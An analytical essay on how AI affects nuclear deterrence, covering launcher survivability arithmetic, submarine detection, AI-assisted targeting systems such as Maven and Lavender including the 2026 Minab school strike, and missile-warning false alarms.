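When an attacker is already very likely to destroy each launcher, small changes in that likelihood have large effects. The table assumes that a state has 100 launchers and that the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one. The last column shows how many launchers the state would need to keep the chance of losing all of them below 5 per cent.

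| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | Launchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 0.003% | 29 |
| 99% | 1 | about 37% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 90% | about 3,000 |

An attacker who destroys nine in ten of a rival's launchers still has almost no chance of escaping retaliation. That chance becomes dangerously high only when the attacker can destroy between 99 and 99.9 per cent of them. No government can demonstrate this in peacetime, because it cannot rehearse the attack on its rival's real launchers.

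The assumption of independence leaves out factors that can save or destroy many launchers at once. Suppose an attacker's tracking system works perfectly nine times out of ten and fails completely the tenth time, because the defender has jammed it or has received a warning and scattered its forces. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the expected number of survivors is still 10, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 per cent to 90 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of cases, all 100 launchers survive and can fire back.

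A single discovery can expose all of a defender's submarines at once, but an attacker that relies on one sensor network may also have it fail completely at the worst moment. A government that knows only the average detection rate cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

### Is concealment eroding?

Lieber and Press think that hiding nuclear forces is harder than ever. In the 1991 Gulf War, they note, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017, when they wrote, American forces had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, could pick up more kinds of signals for longer, and could pass the results to commanders quickly. They accept that finding mobile forces remains "a major challenge", but claim that hiding them is getting harder and that this will affect weaker states most.

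Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies could together make it possible to persistently watch, identify and follow submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. They expect this to weaken deterrence and set off an arms race.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the hider at least as much as the seeker. According to a review of the book by Karadeniz (2025), Geist holds that no amount of sensing can give a military total awareness, because machines, like people, have to reason from uncertain evidence. An opponent can deliberately make that evidence worse. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception into a convincing but wrong picture. Perry World House's *Exploring the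 Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* argues that if AI increases uncertainty in this way, counterforce attacks stay unreliable and nuclear deterrence can hold.

Deception works on recognition software because the software learned from examples. A defender can build a dummy with the outline and heat of a real launcher, or change the real launcher's appearance so that it no longer matches the examples. Suppose a state has 20 launchers and the attacker has 60 weapons, enough to aim three at each launcher. If the state adds 80 dummies that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers, the attacker can target at most 60 of the 100 objects. On average, 8 real launchers will escape attack, even if every weapon hits its target.

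But decoys have to fool every sensor at once. A painted shape may fool a camera but not a radar that detects metal or a receiver that picks up radio traffic. The more kinds of data the searching state combines, the more elaborate and expensive the decoys have to be, and the state using them may not know which sensors it has to fool. Jamming has a different drawback, because a government that blinds its rival's satellites during a crisis to protect its own launchers may appear to be preparing an attack.

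Today's equipment can't settle the dispute, because mobile missiles and the systems that look for them develop in response to each other. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, calls this coevolution. Lieber and Press have the better evidence about sensors, which have plainly improved since 1991. Geist's case rests more on a general limit, and it fits the arithmetic well, because the seeker has to be right about nearly every launcher and a few errors are enough for the hider to succeed.

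How much certainty an attacker needs depends on the situation. In peacetime, even a small chance of retaliation against a city should deter a disarming strike. Sethi relies on this when she writes that deterrence remains partly insulated from AI, since an attacker can never be sure it has disarmed its target. But a leader who believed a nuclear attack was already coming might decide that a strike that destroyed most of the enemy's launchers was better than none. Lieber and Press have this case in mind when they say counterforce weapons could protect American forces, allies and territory if war occurs.

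### Submarines

Experts disagree less about submarines, at least in the newest technical work. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies cited in predictions of transparent oceans. He found that only the use of AI to process signals from passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, can improve detection. He calls even that gain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

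Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, reaches a similar conclusion about the American, Russian and Chinese fleets, and explains the obstacles in more detail. Sonar software makes thousands or even millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or just the sea. Setting it to catch faint sounds swamps operators with false alarms, but making it less sensitive causes it to miss quiet submarines. Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. Submarines have also become quieter, so the distance at which passive sonar can detect them seems to be shrinking despite better processing. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

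Neural networks, the models behind deep learning, have improved some sonar tasks when engineers had good training data and combined the networks with knowledge of ocean physics. They still do worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the noise. AI has advanced a great deal since Stefanick's paper went through security clearance in early 2024, but no program can recover a sound that never reached the microphone. Sanchez's more recent assessment suggests that the advances have not changed these basic limits.

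Stefanick works through a search to show its scale. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. He makes things easy for the hunters: each detects everything within 10 kilometres, raises no false alarms, meets no resistance and knows which fifth of the area each target is in. If the missile submarines stood still, the hunters would need 63 days to cover everything. Moving targets can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding any one of them rises more and more slowly. The usual formula is

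P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where t is the time spent searching and T is the 63 days a full sweep would take. The chance is about 62 per cent after 60 days and about 95 per cent after 180 days. The chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. American missile submarines patrol an area at least ten times as large, and Stefanick expects a search for them to take about ten times as long.

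An attacker can avoid having to search for a missile submarine by following it from the moment it leaves port. The United States did this to Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, which Lieber and Press cite as proof that no hiding place is inherently secure. Stefanick agrees that this happened but doubts that it will happen again. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so a pursuer must manoeuvre to locate its target, and it can do this unnoticed only if it is quieter than the target and at least as fast. Soviet submarines were noisy, but newer Russian ones are nearly as quiet as American ones. The United States also had 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985, and attack submarines also have to protect aircraft carriers and sink enemy ships.

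The defender can also search for the vessels hunting its submarines. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, called bastions, where they can lay sensors and mines and fly patrol aircraft. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely on any given day to find an intruder as the intruder is to find its target, the defender will make the first detection about three times in four. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected pursuer past a line of sensors on the seabed. AI probably helps the defender more here, because fixed sensors in familiar water collect years of data from which a model can learn the normal background.

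Observers can easily confuse China's ambitions for detecting submarines with its capabilities. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a commission of the US Congress about a programme called "Transparent Ocean", which would link seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. An AI layer called the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine their reports. Horowitz judged that the network was still in research and prototyping, and thought full transparency unlikely, largely because data is hard to send through water. Chinese researchers have also tested a magnetic sensor carried by a drone, but tracking submarines over a large area would require a huge network of similar devices.

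Chinese articles cited by Asia Times go much further, claiming that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. The same report mentions a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. An older Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?*, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned in its subtitle that avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Forecasts that far ahead depend on future breakthroughs in sensing, whereas Sanchez and Stefanick start from the physics of known sensors.

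Even a successful Chinese sensor network would mostly cover the seas near China, where it would endanger American attack submarines in a war over Taiwan. American missile submarines can fire from thousands of kilometres away and do not need to enter those waters. But the sensors could help China protect its own missile submarines, which would make its second strike more secure.

### Who is most exposed, and how do they respond?

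Small arsenals are the most vulnerable. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a state with 100 launchers has a 37 per cent chance of losing them all, and a state with 20 has an 82 per cent chance. North Korea and Pakistan have no missile submarines on patrol to retaliate with if they lose their launchers on land. North Korea is also small and closely watched, and its launchers have fewer roads to hide along than Russia's.

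Britain's small force is different because it has only one submarine at sea at a time. On Stefanick's assumptions, two hunters who knew which 600,000 square kilometres to search would have a 62 per cent chance of finding a single submarine in 60 days, compared with a 10 per cent chance of finding all five in his example. In an area ten times as large, their chance of finding the single submarine would fall to about 9 per cent. A lone submarine is therefore fairly safe as long as it has a whole ocean to hide in and nobody follows it out of port.

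A state that fears for its forces can build more launchers, but this becomes expensive. As the last column of the table shows, the defender needs about ten times as many launchers each time the attacker cuts its failures to a tenth. Lieber and Press conclude that further nuclear reductions could be dangerous, because reductions leave fewer targets while the conventional weapons and sensors used against them keep improving. They advise the United States to keep its arsenal large and to improve its counterforce weapons. That may protect the United States, but it also gives a rival that sees its own launchers at greater risk a strong reason to build more. Decoys are cheaper and do not threaten the other side with extra warheads.

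Dispersal also creates risks. Launchers scattered across the countryside are harder to hit, but if they carry nuclear warheads, the state has to guard the warheads on public roads and entrust them to more junior officers. A rival may also interpret the movement as preparation for an attack. A state that usually disperses its launchers only in a crisis therefore has to decide whether to move them early and alarm its rival, or wait and risk moving them too late.

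The most dangerous response is to plan on firing sooner, either by keeping weapons on higher alert or launching on warning. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, says some observers worry that small nuclear states have a reason to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons. In an essay for the *Texas National Security Review*, Horowitz (2026) suggests that governments with less confidence in their second strike are also more likely to adopt AI in their own forces in ways that could speed up escalation. The argument is plausible, but he calls the evidence uncertain because military AI is still new.

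Even unreliable tracking can provoke these responses. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND report in which Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that AI may be destabilising because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty".

### Can better reconnaissance reassure?

Better reconnaissance might also calm governments that distrust each other, as the two Tsinghua University researchers whom Saalman cites argued in 2018. They warned that American technology for tracking mobile launchers was increasing Chinese and Russian concern about retaliation, and that leaders might come to face a choice between attacking too early and losing the war. But they called the instability AI causes "not completely unsolvable" and proposed stronger silos as one technical remedy, which looks less promising if Lieber and Press are right about modern accuracy.

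Saalman found a similar argument in a 2022 article by a scholar at Dalian Maritime University. The scholar thought AI could make it easier to check whether states are following arms-control agreements, and make early warning more reliable, so that leaders are less likely to misjudge what they see.

Checking that a rival isn't preparing a large attack requires less recent imagery than targeting its mobile launchers. A photograph taken two hours ago can show that the launchers were still in their garrisons, which is good evidence that no large attack was being prepared. But it is nearly useless for hitting a launcher that has since driven away, which could now be anywhere in an area of more than 31,000 square kilometres. Two governments could therefore both benefit from frequent pictures of each other's bases, provided that neither can track the launchers after they leave.

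A government that can see all of an opponent's mobile missile launchers in garrison may feel safer, but it also knows where to strike them when they are easiest to destroy. A state with submarines at sea can tolerate this exposure, since an attack on its garrisons would not disarm it. North Korea, which has no such reserve, would have more reason to hide its launchers, even if doing so made its opponents more nervous.

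## What does AI change in choosing and striking targets?

Finding an enemy launcher or headquarters is only the start of an attack. Officers then have to identify it, put it on a target list, choose a weapon, get approval, carry out the strike and check the damage. Armed forces call this sequence the targeting cycle or, less formally, the kill chain. The American military now runs much of it through one program, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a detailed public description. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.)

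### The targeting cycle, step by step

Software has greatly changed the first step, finding targets. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Image-recognition models search satellite images and drone video and mark possible targets. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images.

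An analyst identifies the object by checking the model's label against radar, intercepted signals and other reports shown on the same map. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting such data and 3 per cent analysing it.

The analyst can then nominate the object as a target. Accounts differ on how much language models do at this step. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven and Anthropic's Claude together to generate lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Both accounts could be true if Claude mostly sorts and summarises existing records.

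Next, Maven matches the target with a weapon. It ranks nearby aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. Staff previously used eight or nine separate systems to get from detecting a target to ordering a strike.

A person still approves the strike, but may spend less time on it. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites press reports that an operator can sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. (Christopher Ford is a former American arms-control official.)

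Software helps least with the strike itself, because it cannot make missiles fly faster or replace those already fired. It helps more with the damage assessment that follows. Klare says that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

An American official quoted by CSIS said that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven matched the performance of the main American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. These figures describe speed and labour in favourable conditions, and give little indication of how often the targets were correct.

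### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. But according to the Department of War's briefing transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Caine also said the attack followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. Much of the first day's target list therefore existed before the war.

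The military's later totals support the same conclusion. The table combines Caine's figure with counts reported by Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), Israel National News and DefenseScoop, the total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and a White House figure that Klare cites. The daily averages are approximate because the totals are rounded.

| Time of count | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
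|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 350 |
| 11 March | More than 5,500 | 500 |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | 320 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The pace fell by about three-quarters on the second day, then settled at a few hundred targets a day for more than a month. That is still a great many to find, check and approve. Nobody outside the military knows how many of these targets Maven found and how many came from older lists. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

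### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school.

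Published death tolls for the strike on the Iranian school range from 157 to 182. In March, before a list of names was public, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 dead and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. The research group Airwars then spent months identifying victims from public sources. It named 157 people, 123 of them children, and put the likely total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths.

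The highest figure comes from reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed. According to the Associated Press, state media gave 168 as the total killed, so some reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The low and high ends of Airwars' range differ by 11 people. Even if all 11 were children, the number of children would be 134.

The United States was fairly clearly responsible for the strike, although the government has not formally accepted responsibility. CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week the military's own first reviews pointed to an American strike. President Trump has said that he did not think the United States was responsible, but also that an American mistake was possible.

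Explanations of the mistake differ mainly in how large a role they give software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the base was a "deliberate" target, meaning a target that analysts choose in advance from intelligence files, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, people missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, and AI might have caught the error. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the war, but the people who developed the targets did not know this.

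Cohen's sources put more blame on haste. They say the software that officers used to develop targets contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" to have enough targets at the start of the war. If so, this was the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning from the software. Staff cuts may also have contributed, since Hegseth had shrunk the Pentagon office that was updating its lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

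Some evidence also implicates Maven. Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Klare describes a preliminary CENTCOM assessment in which the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not adequately supervised. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

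These accounts can be reconciled. An old record could have passed through Maven as a recommendation and reached commanders who were too rushed to check it. In that case, Maven did not create the error, but it made checking each target harder by helping the military attack so many at once. Only the Pentagon's investigation could confirm this, and the Pentagon had not released it by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

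The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report, says that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have meanwhile made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM also uses more public information and reviews planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, and none of the published changes would stop a commander from ignoring another warning.

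### Lavender

Israel's best-known targeting program, Lavender, identifies people rather than buildings. It uses machine learning to sort data about the residents of Gaza and pick out those who resemble known militants. Ford cites reports that it helped the Israeli military compile a list of 37,000 people with suspected ties to Hamas. A former legal adviser to the military told *Time* magazine that about 20 intelligence officers once needed some 250 days to produce 200 to 250 targets, and that AI could do the same in a week.

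The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* interviewed intelligence officers for its account. According to the summary in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), soldiers early in the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, although the system made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

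The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree partly about what to call the program, but also about how analysts checked targets. The officers described what people did under pressure, while the military largely restated its rules, which could have existed without everyone following them. Outsiders have no records showing how often that happened.

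### Faster, but more accurate?

There is good evidence from Iran and Gaza that software lets a small staff produce and process many more targets, but it does not show whether those targets are better or worse than the ones people would have chosen unaided. To find out, researchers would have to give teams with and without AI the same information about the same sites and then establish what was really there, and no such test is public.

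According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are now old, and they cover only recognising objects in images, which is one step in the targeting cycle. Analysts are also supposed to check Maven's labels, and neither score measures how accurate analysts and Maven are together.

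A more accurate system can still cause more mistakes if a military uses it to strike more targets. Suppose a staff without AI strikes 100 targets a day and 2 per cent of those strikes hit the wrong place, or two a day. If AI halves the error rate to 1 per cent but raises the number of strikes to 1,000 a day, ten strikes a day hit the wrong place.

Militaries learn how often their strikes go wrong by assessing the damage afterward. Software can shorten that review, but someone still has to order it, and this is easy to neglect. After Minab, commanders did not order the third and most thorough stage of the usual review, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike, while another official said that the separate investigation had replaced the third stage.

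### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the same kind of campaign against a nuclear-armed state could threaten its deterrent. Caine said that cyber and space units moved first, "blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond". Aircraft and missiles then struck command centres, air defences and ballistic missile sites. In China or Russia, some of these targets would belong to the nuclear force. Leaders would lose parts of their deterrent and some of the sensors they need to assess the damage.

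A force that can strike 1,000 places in a day can attack more sites than most nuclear-armed states have launchers. Conventional weapons make this threat more believable, because a president might use them when a nuclear first strike would be unthinkable. But the first day of strikes on Iran is a poor guide to how well such an attack would work, because the United States had prepared for months or years and faced an opponent that could not stop its aircraft. Dispersed launchers would be harder to hit, and buried targets can take longer to reach. The B-2 bombers that attacked Iran's underground facilities, for example, flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States.

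An attacker might also hit nuclear forces without meaning to. Ford describes leaders in a war between nuclear-armed states as playing two games at once, one to win the conventional fighting and the other to prevent nuclear escalation. Software trained to win the first may recommend moves that are disastrous in the second. China's DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, threatens American aircraft carriers, so a program that ranks targets by the danger they pose to ships would put DF-26 launchers near the top. Chinese leaders who saw these launchers destroyed one after another might conclude that a disarming attack had begun, and fire their remaining nuclear weapons.

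Shared command systems carry the same risk, because an attacker who wants to cut off an army may also cut off a missile force. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) calls this the "entanglement problem".

Ford acknowledges that this danger exists in any intense war between nuclear powers. AI adds to it by changing the attacker's plan faster than the attacker's leaders can follow. An officer with 45 seconds per target may notice that a site is a missile base, but will have little time to consider how the enemy's president would react to losing it. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 suggests that governments can keep such attacks limited when they try, though it involved far fewer targets than the first day in Iran.

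Software could also reduce the danger. A military could mark in its database every site with a possible nuclear role and require a senior leader's approval before anyone attacks it. A program could apply that rule consistently to thousands of targets. But the rule would depend on current records and on commanders heeding the warnings. In Minab, by Cohen's account, the records were out of date and commanders did not heed the warnings.

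### Revising nuclear plans in a crisis

Similar software could choose targets for nuclear weapons. Military staffs prepare nuclear strike plans in advance, and Ford believes that an American president has quite limited choices during an attack warning. Adaptive targeting means updating those plans as new intelligence arrives. If satellites detected missiles leaving some of an enemy's silos, software could move the empty silos below the full ones on the target list and reassign the warheads. An operator would review the new plan and could override it before it went to the crews.

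Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter American nuclear systems mainly through warning and decision support, and secondarily through targeting. They base this on official priorities and public documents, which are better evidence of what the military wants than of what it has installed.

Ford thinks such tools could be stabilising. A president with only minutes to decide might want to spare a target near a large city, but the staff may be unable to work out a new plan in time. AI could quickly estimate the military effect and civilian deaths from several alternative plans. Ford accepts that experienced advisers with hours or days would do better, but points out that a president under attack would probably have neither the advisers nor the time.

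But a plan made in minutes gets much less checking than one made over months, and the file on the Minab base was wrong even though the base had been on American lists for years. Leaders might also be readier to use nuclear weapons if software always offered them a small, tailored strike with a reassuringly low estimate of deaths. A rival that relies on moving its launchers would be less sure they were safe if the United States could re-aim its warheads during a crisis, and it might fire earlier as a result.

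Ford goes further when he considers an all-out nuclear war that has already begun. The attacker's aim would be "damage limitation", destroying as many of the enemy's remaining weapons as possible before they are fired. Since speed would matter more than anything else, he sees some logic in letting AI choose and attack these targets by itself, as a warship's automatic gun does with incoming missiles. But somebody would first have to decide that all-out war had begun, and if they were wrong, the software could turn a limited exchange into a full-scale war.

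### Could conventional precision replace nuclear weapons?

Better conventional targeting may also make governments less dependent on nuclear weapons. In the past, a military that could not hit a bunker precisely might need a nuclear warhead to be sure of destroying it. If a conventional weapon will do, a president has an option besides using nuclear weapons or doing nothing. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration cited the growth of American conventional power as one reason the country could rely less on its nuclear arsenal.

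The attacks on Iran partly support the argument, since the United States struck deeply buried facilities without using nuclear weapons. But Trump claimed that the earlier American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, in 2025, had "obliterated" the country's capabilities, and the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that they had not. Some targets may remain too deep or too well protected for conventional weapons to destroy, however quickly software can select them.

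The argument also applies mainly to the side with the better conventional forces. Russia already reserves the right to answer some conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons partly to offset India's stronger conventional forces. If AI makes American or Indian conventional strikes more effective, American or Indian leaders may need nuclear weapons less, but Russian or Pakistani leaders may decide they need them more.

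## Can AI improve missile warning and missile defence?

A government that fears an attack on its nuclear forces wants to detect incoming missiles early and, if possible, shoot them down. Both tasks depend on software that can tell missiles from other objects within minutes. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces American warning systems back to SAGE, a semi-automatic network that the United States began in the early 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. Machine learning could make warning and defence more accurate, but it could also encourage leaders to fire before enemy missiles land, and encourage their rivals to build more missiles.

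### The warning chain

Infrared satellites detect a long-range missile while its engines burn, only during the first few minutes of flight. The warheads then coast through space, where they are much colder and harder for these satellites to follow, and ground radars have to take over. Most radars cannot detect objects beyond the horizon, so they usually pick up a missile several minutes after the satellites do.

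Computers then correlate the reports, checking whether the satellite and the radar have detected the same object. Saltini and colleagues explain that the American system automatically raises an alert when readings such as a strong heat source or a ballistic path cross preset thresholds and two kinds of sensor agree. Officers at command centres then assess the alert.

Machine learning could help most with the sorting that comes before this assessment. A fixed threshold forces a compromise between false alarms and missed targets, as in sonar, whereas a model trained on many past signals can weigh several features at once. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare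 the heat from a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or detect the odd readings of a failing sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi gives no figures for how many false alarms any of these tools would prevent.

### Two false alarms

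On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre south of Moscow, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

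A failed computer chip caused an American false alarm on 3 June 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But displays elsewhere did not match, and officers who contacted the radar and satellite sites learned that the sensors there had detected nothing. The chip was in the equipment that sent out warning messages, and it was putting the digit 2 where there should have been zeros.

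AI might have helped in both cases. A model trained on many cloud reflections might have dismissed the Soviet signal, and a fault-detection program might have caught the stray 2s. But Petrov also relied on his idea of how a nuclear war would start, which satellites could not provide. Agahi similarly writes that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context to tell whether a launch is a threat. Engineers could program in Petrov's rule that real attacks are large, but the software would then dismiss a small surprise strike meant to kill the country's leaders.

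### How often does an alarm mean an attack?

Nuclear attacks are so unlikely on any given day that even an excellent sensor would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, that a sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, nearly all of which the sensor would detect, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean an attack only about 1 per cent of the time. The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

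P(attack, given an alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the daily chance of an attack, d is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and f is the daily chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. The table applies it to four warning systems.

| Warning system | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm means an attack | Chance of a false alarm within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
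| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% | about 67% |
| One sensor with false alarms ten times rarer | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% | about 10% |
| Two independent sensors of the original quality, which must agree | 1 in 100 million | about 99% | about 0.01% |
| The same two sensors, sharing 1% of their false alarms | about 1 in a million | about 50% | about 1% |

Adding a second independent sensor helps far more than improving the first tenfold, because a false alarm from both would require both to go wrong on the same day by chance. The pair misses slightly more attacks, two in 1,000 instead of one. But the benefit depends on the sensors being independent. If only 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other, an alarm from both is right only about half the time. If 10 per cent do, it is right about 9 per cent of the time, and most of the benefit of the second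 sensor is lost.

AI could create such shared causes. If a military uses the same model to interpret satellite and radar data, or trains two models on the same simulated attacks, one unusual event may cause errors in both interpretations. Like the equipment that failed in 1980, a program that combines every feed into a single picture comes after the sensors and can corrupt all their reports at once. Officers caught the 1980 fault because they could ask each site separately. A state that adds AI to its warning system could keep this protection by having separate teams build the models from different data and giving operators direct access to the raw readings.

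The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, a leader might put the chance of attack at one in 1,000 per day. An alarm from the same single sensor would then be real about 91 per cent of the time. But a crisis also brings jamming, exercises and conventional missile launches. If these made false alarms ten times more common, the figure would drop to about 50 per cent. Leaders who already expect war may not allow for the extra false alarms.

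### Training for an event that has never happened

No state has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers have no data from such an attack to train a model on. They do have data from missile tests, space launches and conventional wars, but these differ from a nuclear attack. A test usually involves one missile from a known site, while a nuclear attack might involve hundreds fired together after the attacker had jammed or damaged the sensors. Engineers can simulate such an attack, but a model trained on simulations learns the simulation designers' assumptions about the enemy.

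The lack of data also makes a low error rate hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms happen on fewer than one day in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. For one day in 100,000, it would take 820 years. Engineers can shorten the wait by running new software on decades of archived sensor data, but most of that data came from older sensors, and every major update to the model requires another check.

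### China's early-warning counterstrike

False alarms are most dangerous for a state that plans to launch on warning. The United States and Russia have had the option to do this for decades, and China appears to be acquiring it. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) calls the Chinese version "early warning counterstrike" and judges that China probably made progress towards it in 2024.

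According to the report, China probably launched two more infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Its satellites reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can probably confirm the alert by detecting missiles thousands of kilometres away. China has also likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. In December 2024 its forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as they would have to in a counterstrike.

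Chinese leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide whether to launch if an American missile took 30 minutes to arrive, the alert came after four minutes, and crews needed five minutes to receive an order and launch. But the leaders may want to wait for radar to confirm the attack. A warhead travels at about 7 kilometres a second, so a radar that detects it 4,000 kilometres away would do so less than ten minutes before impact, leaving under five minutes for the decision. Better software cannot make a missile rise above the radar's horizon sooner. It could shorten the processing between detection and alert, but on the Pentagon's figures that step takes only one and a half to two and a half minutes.

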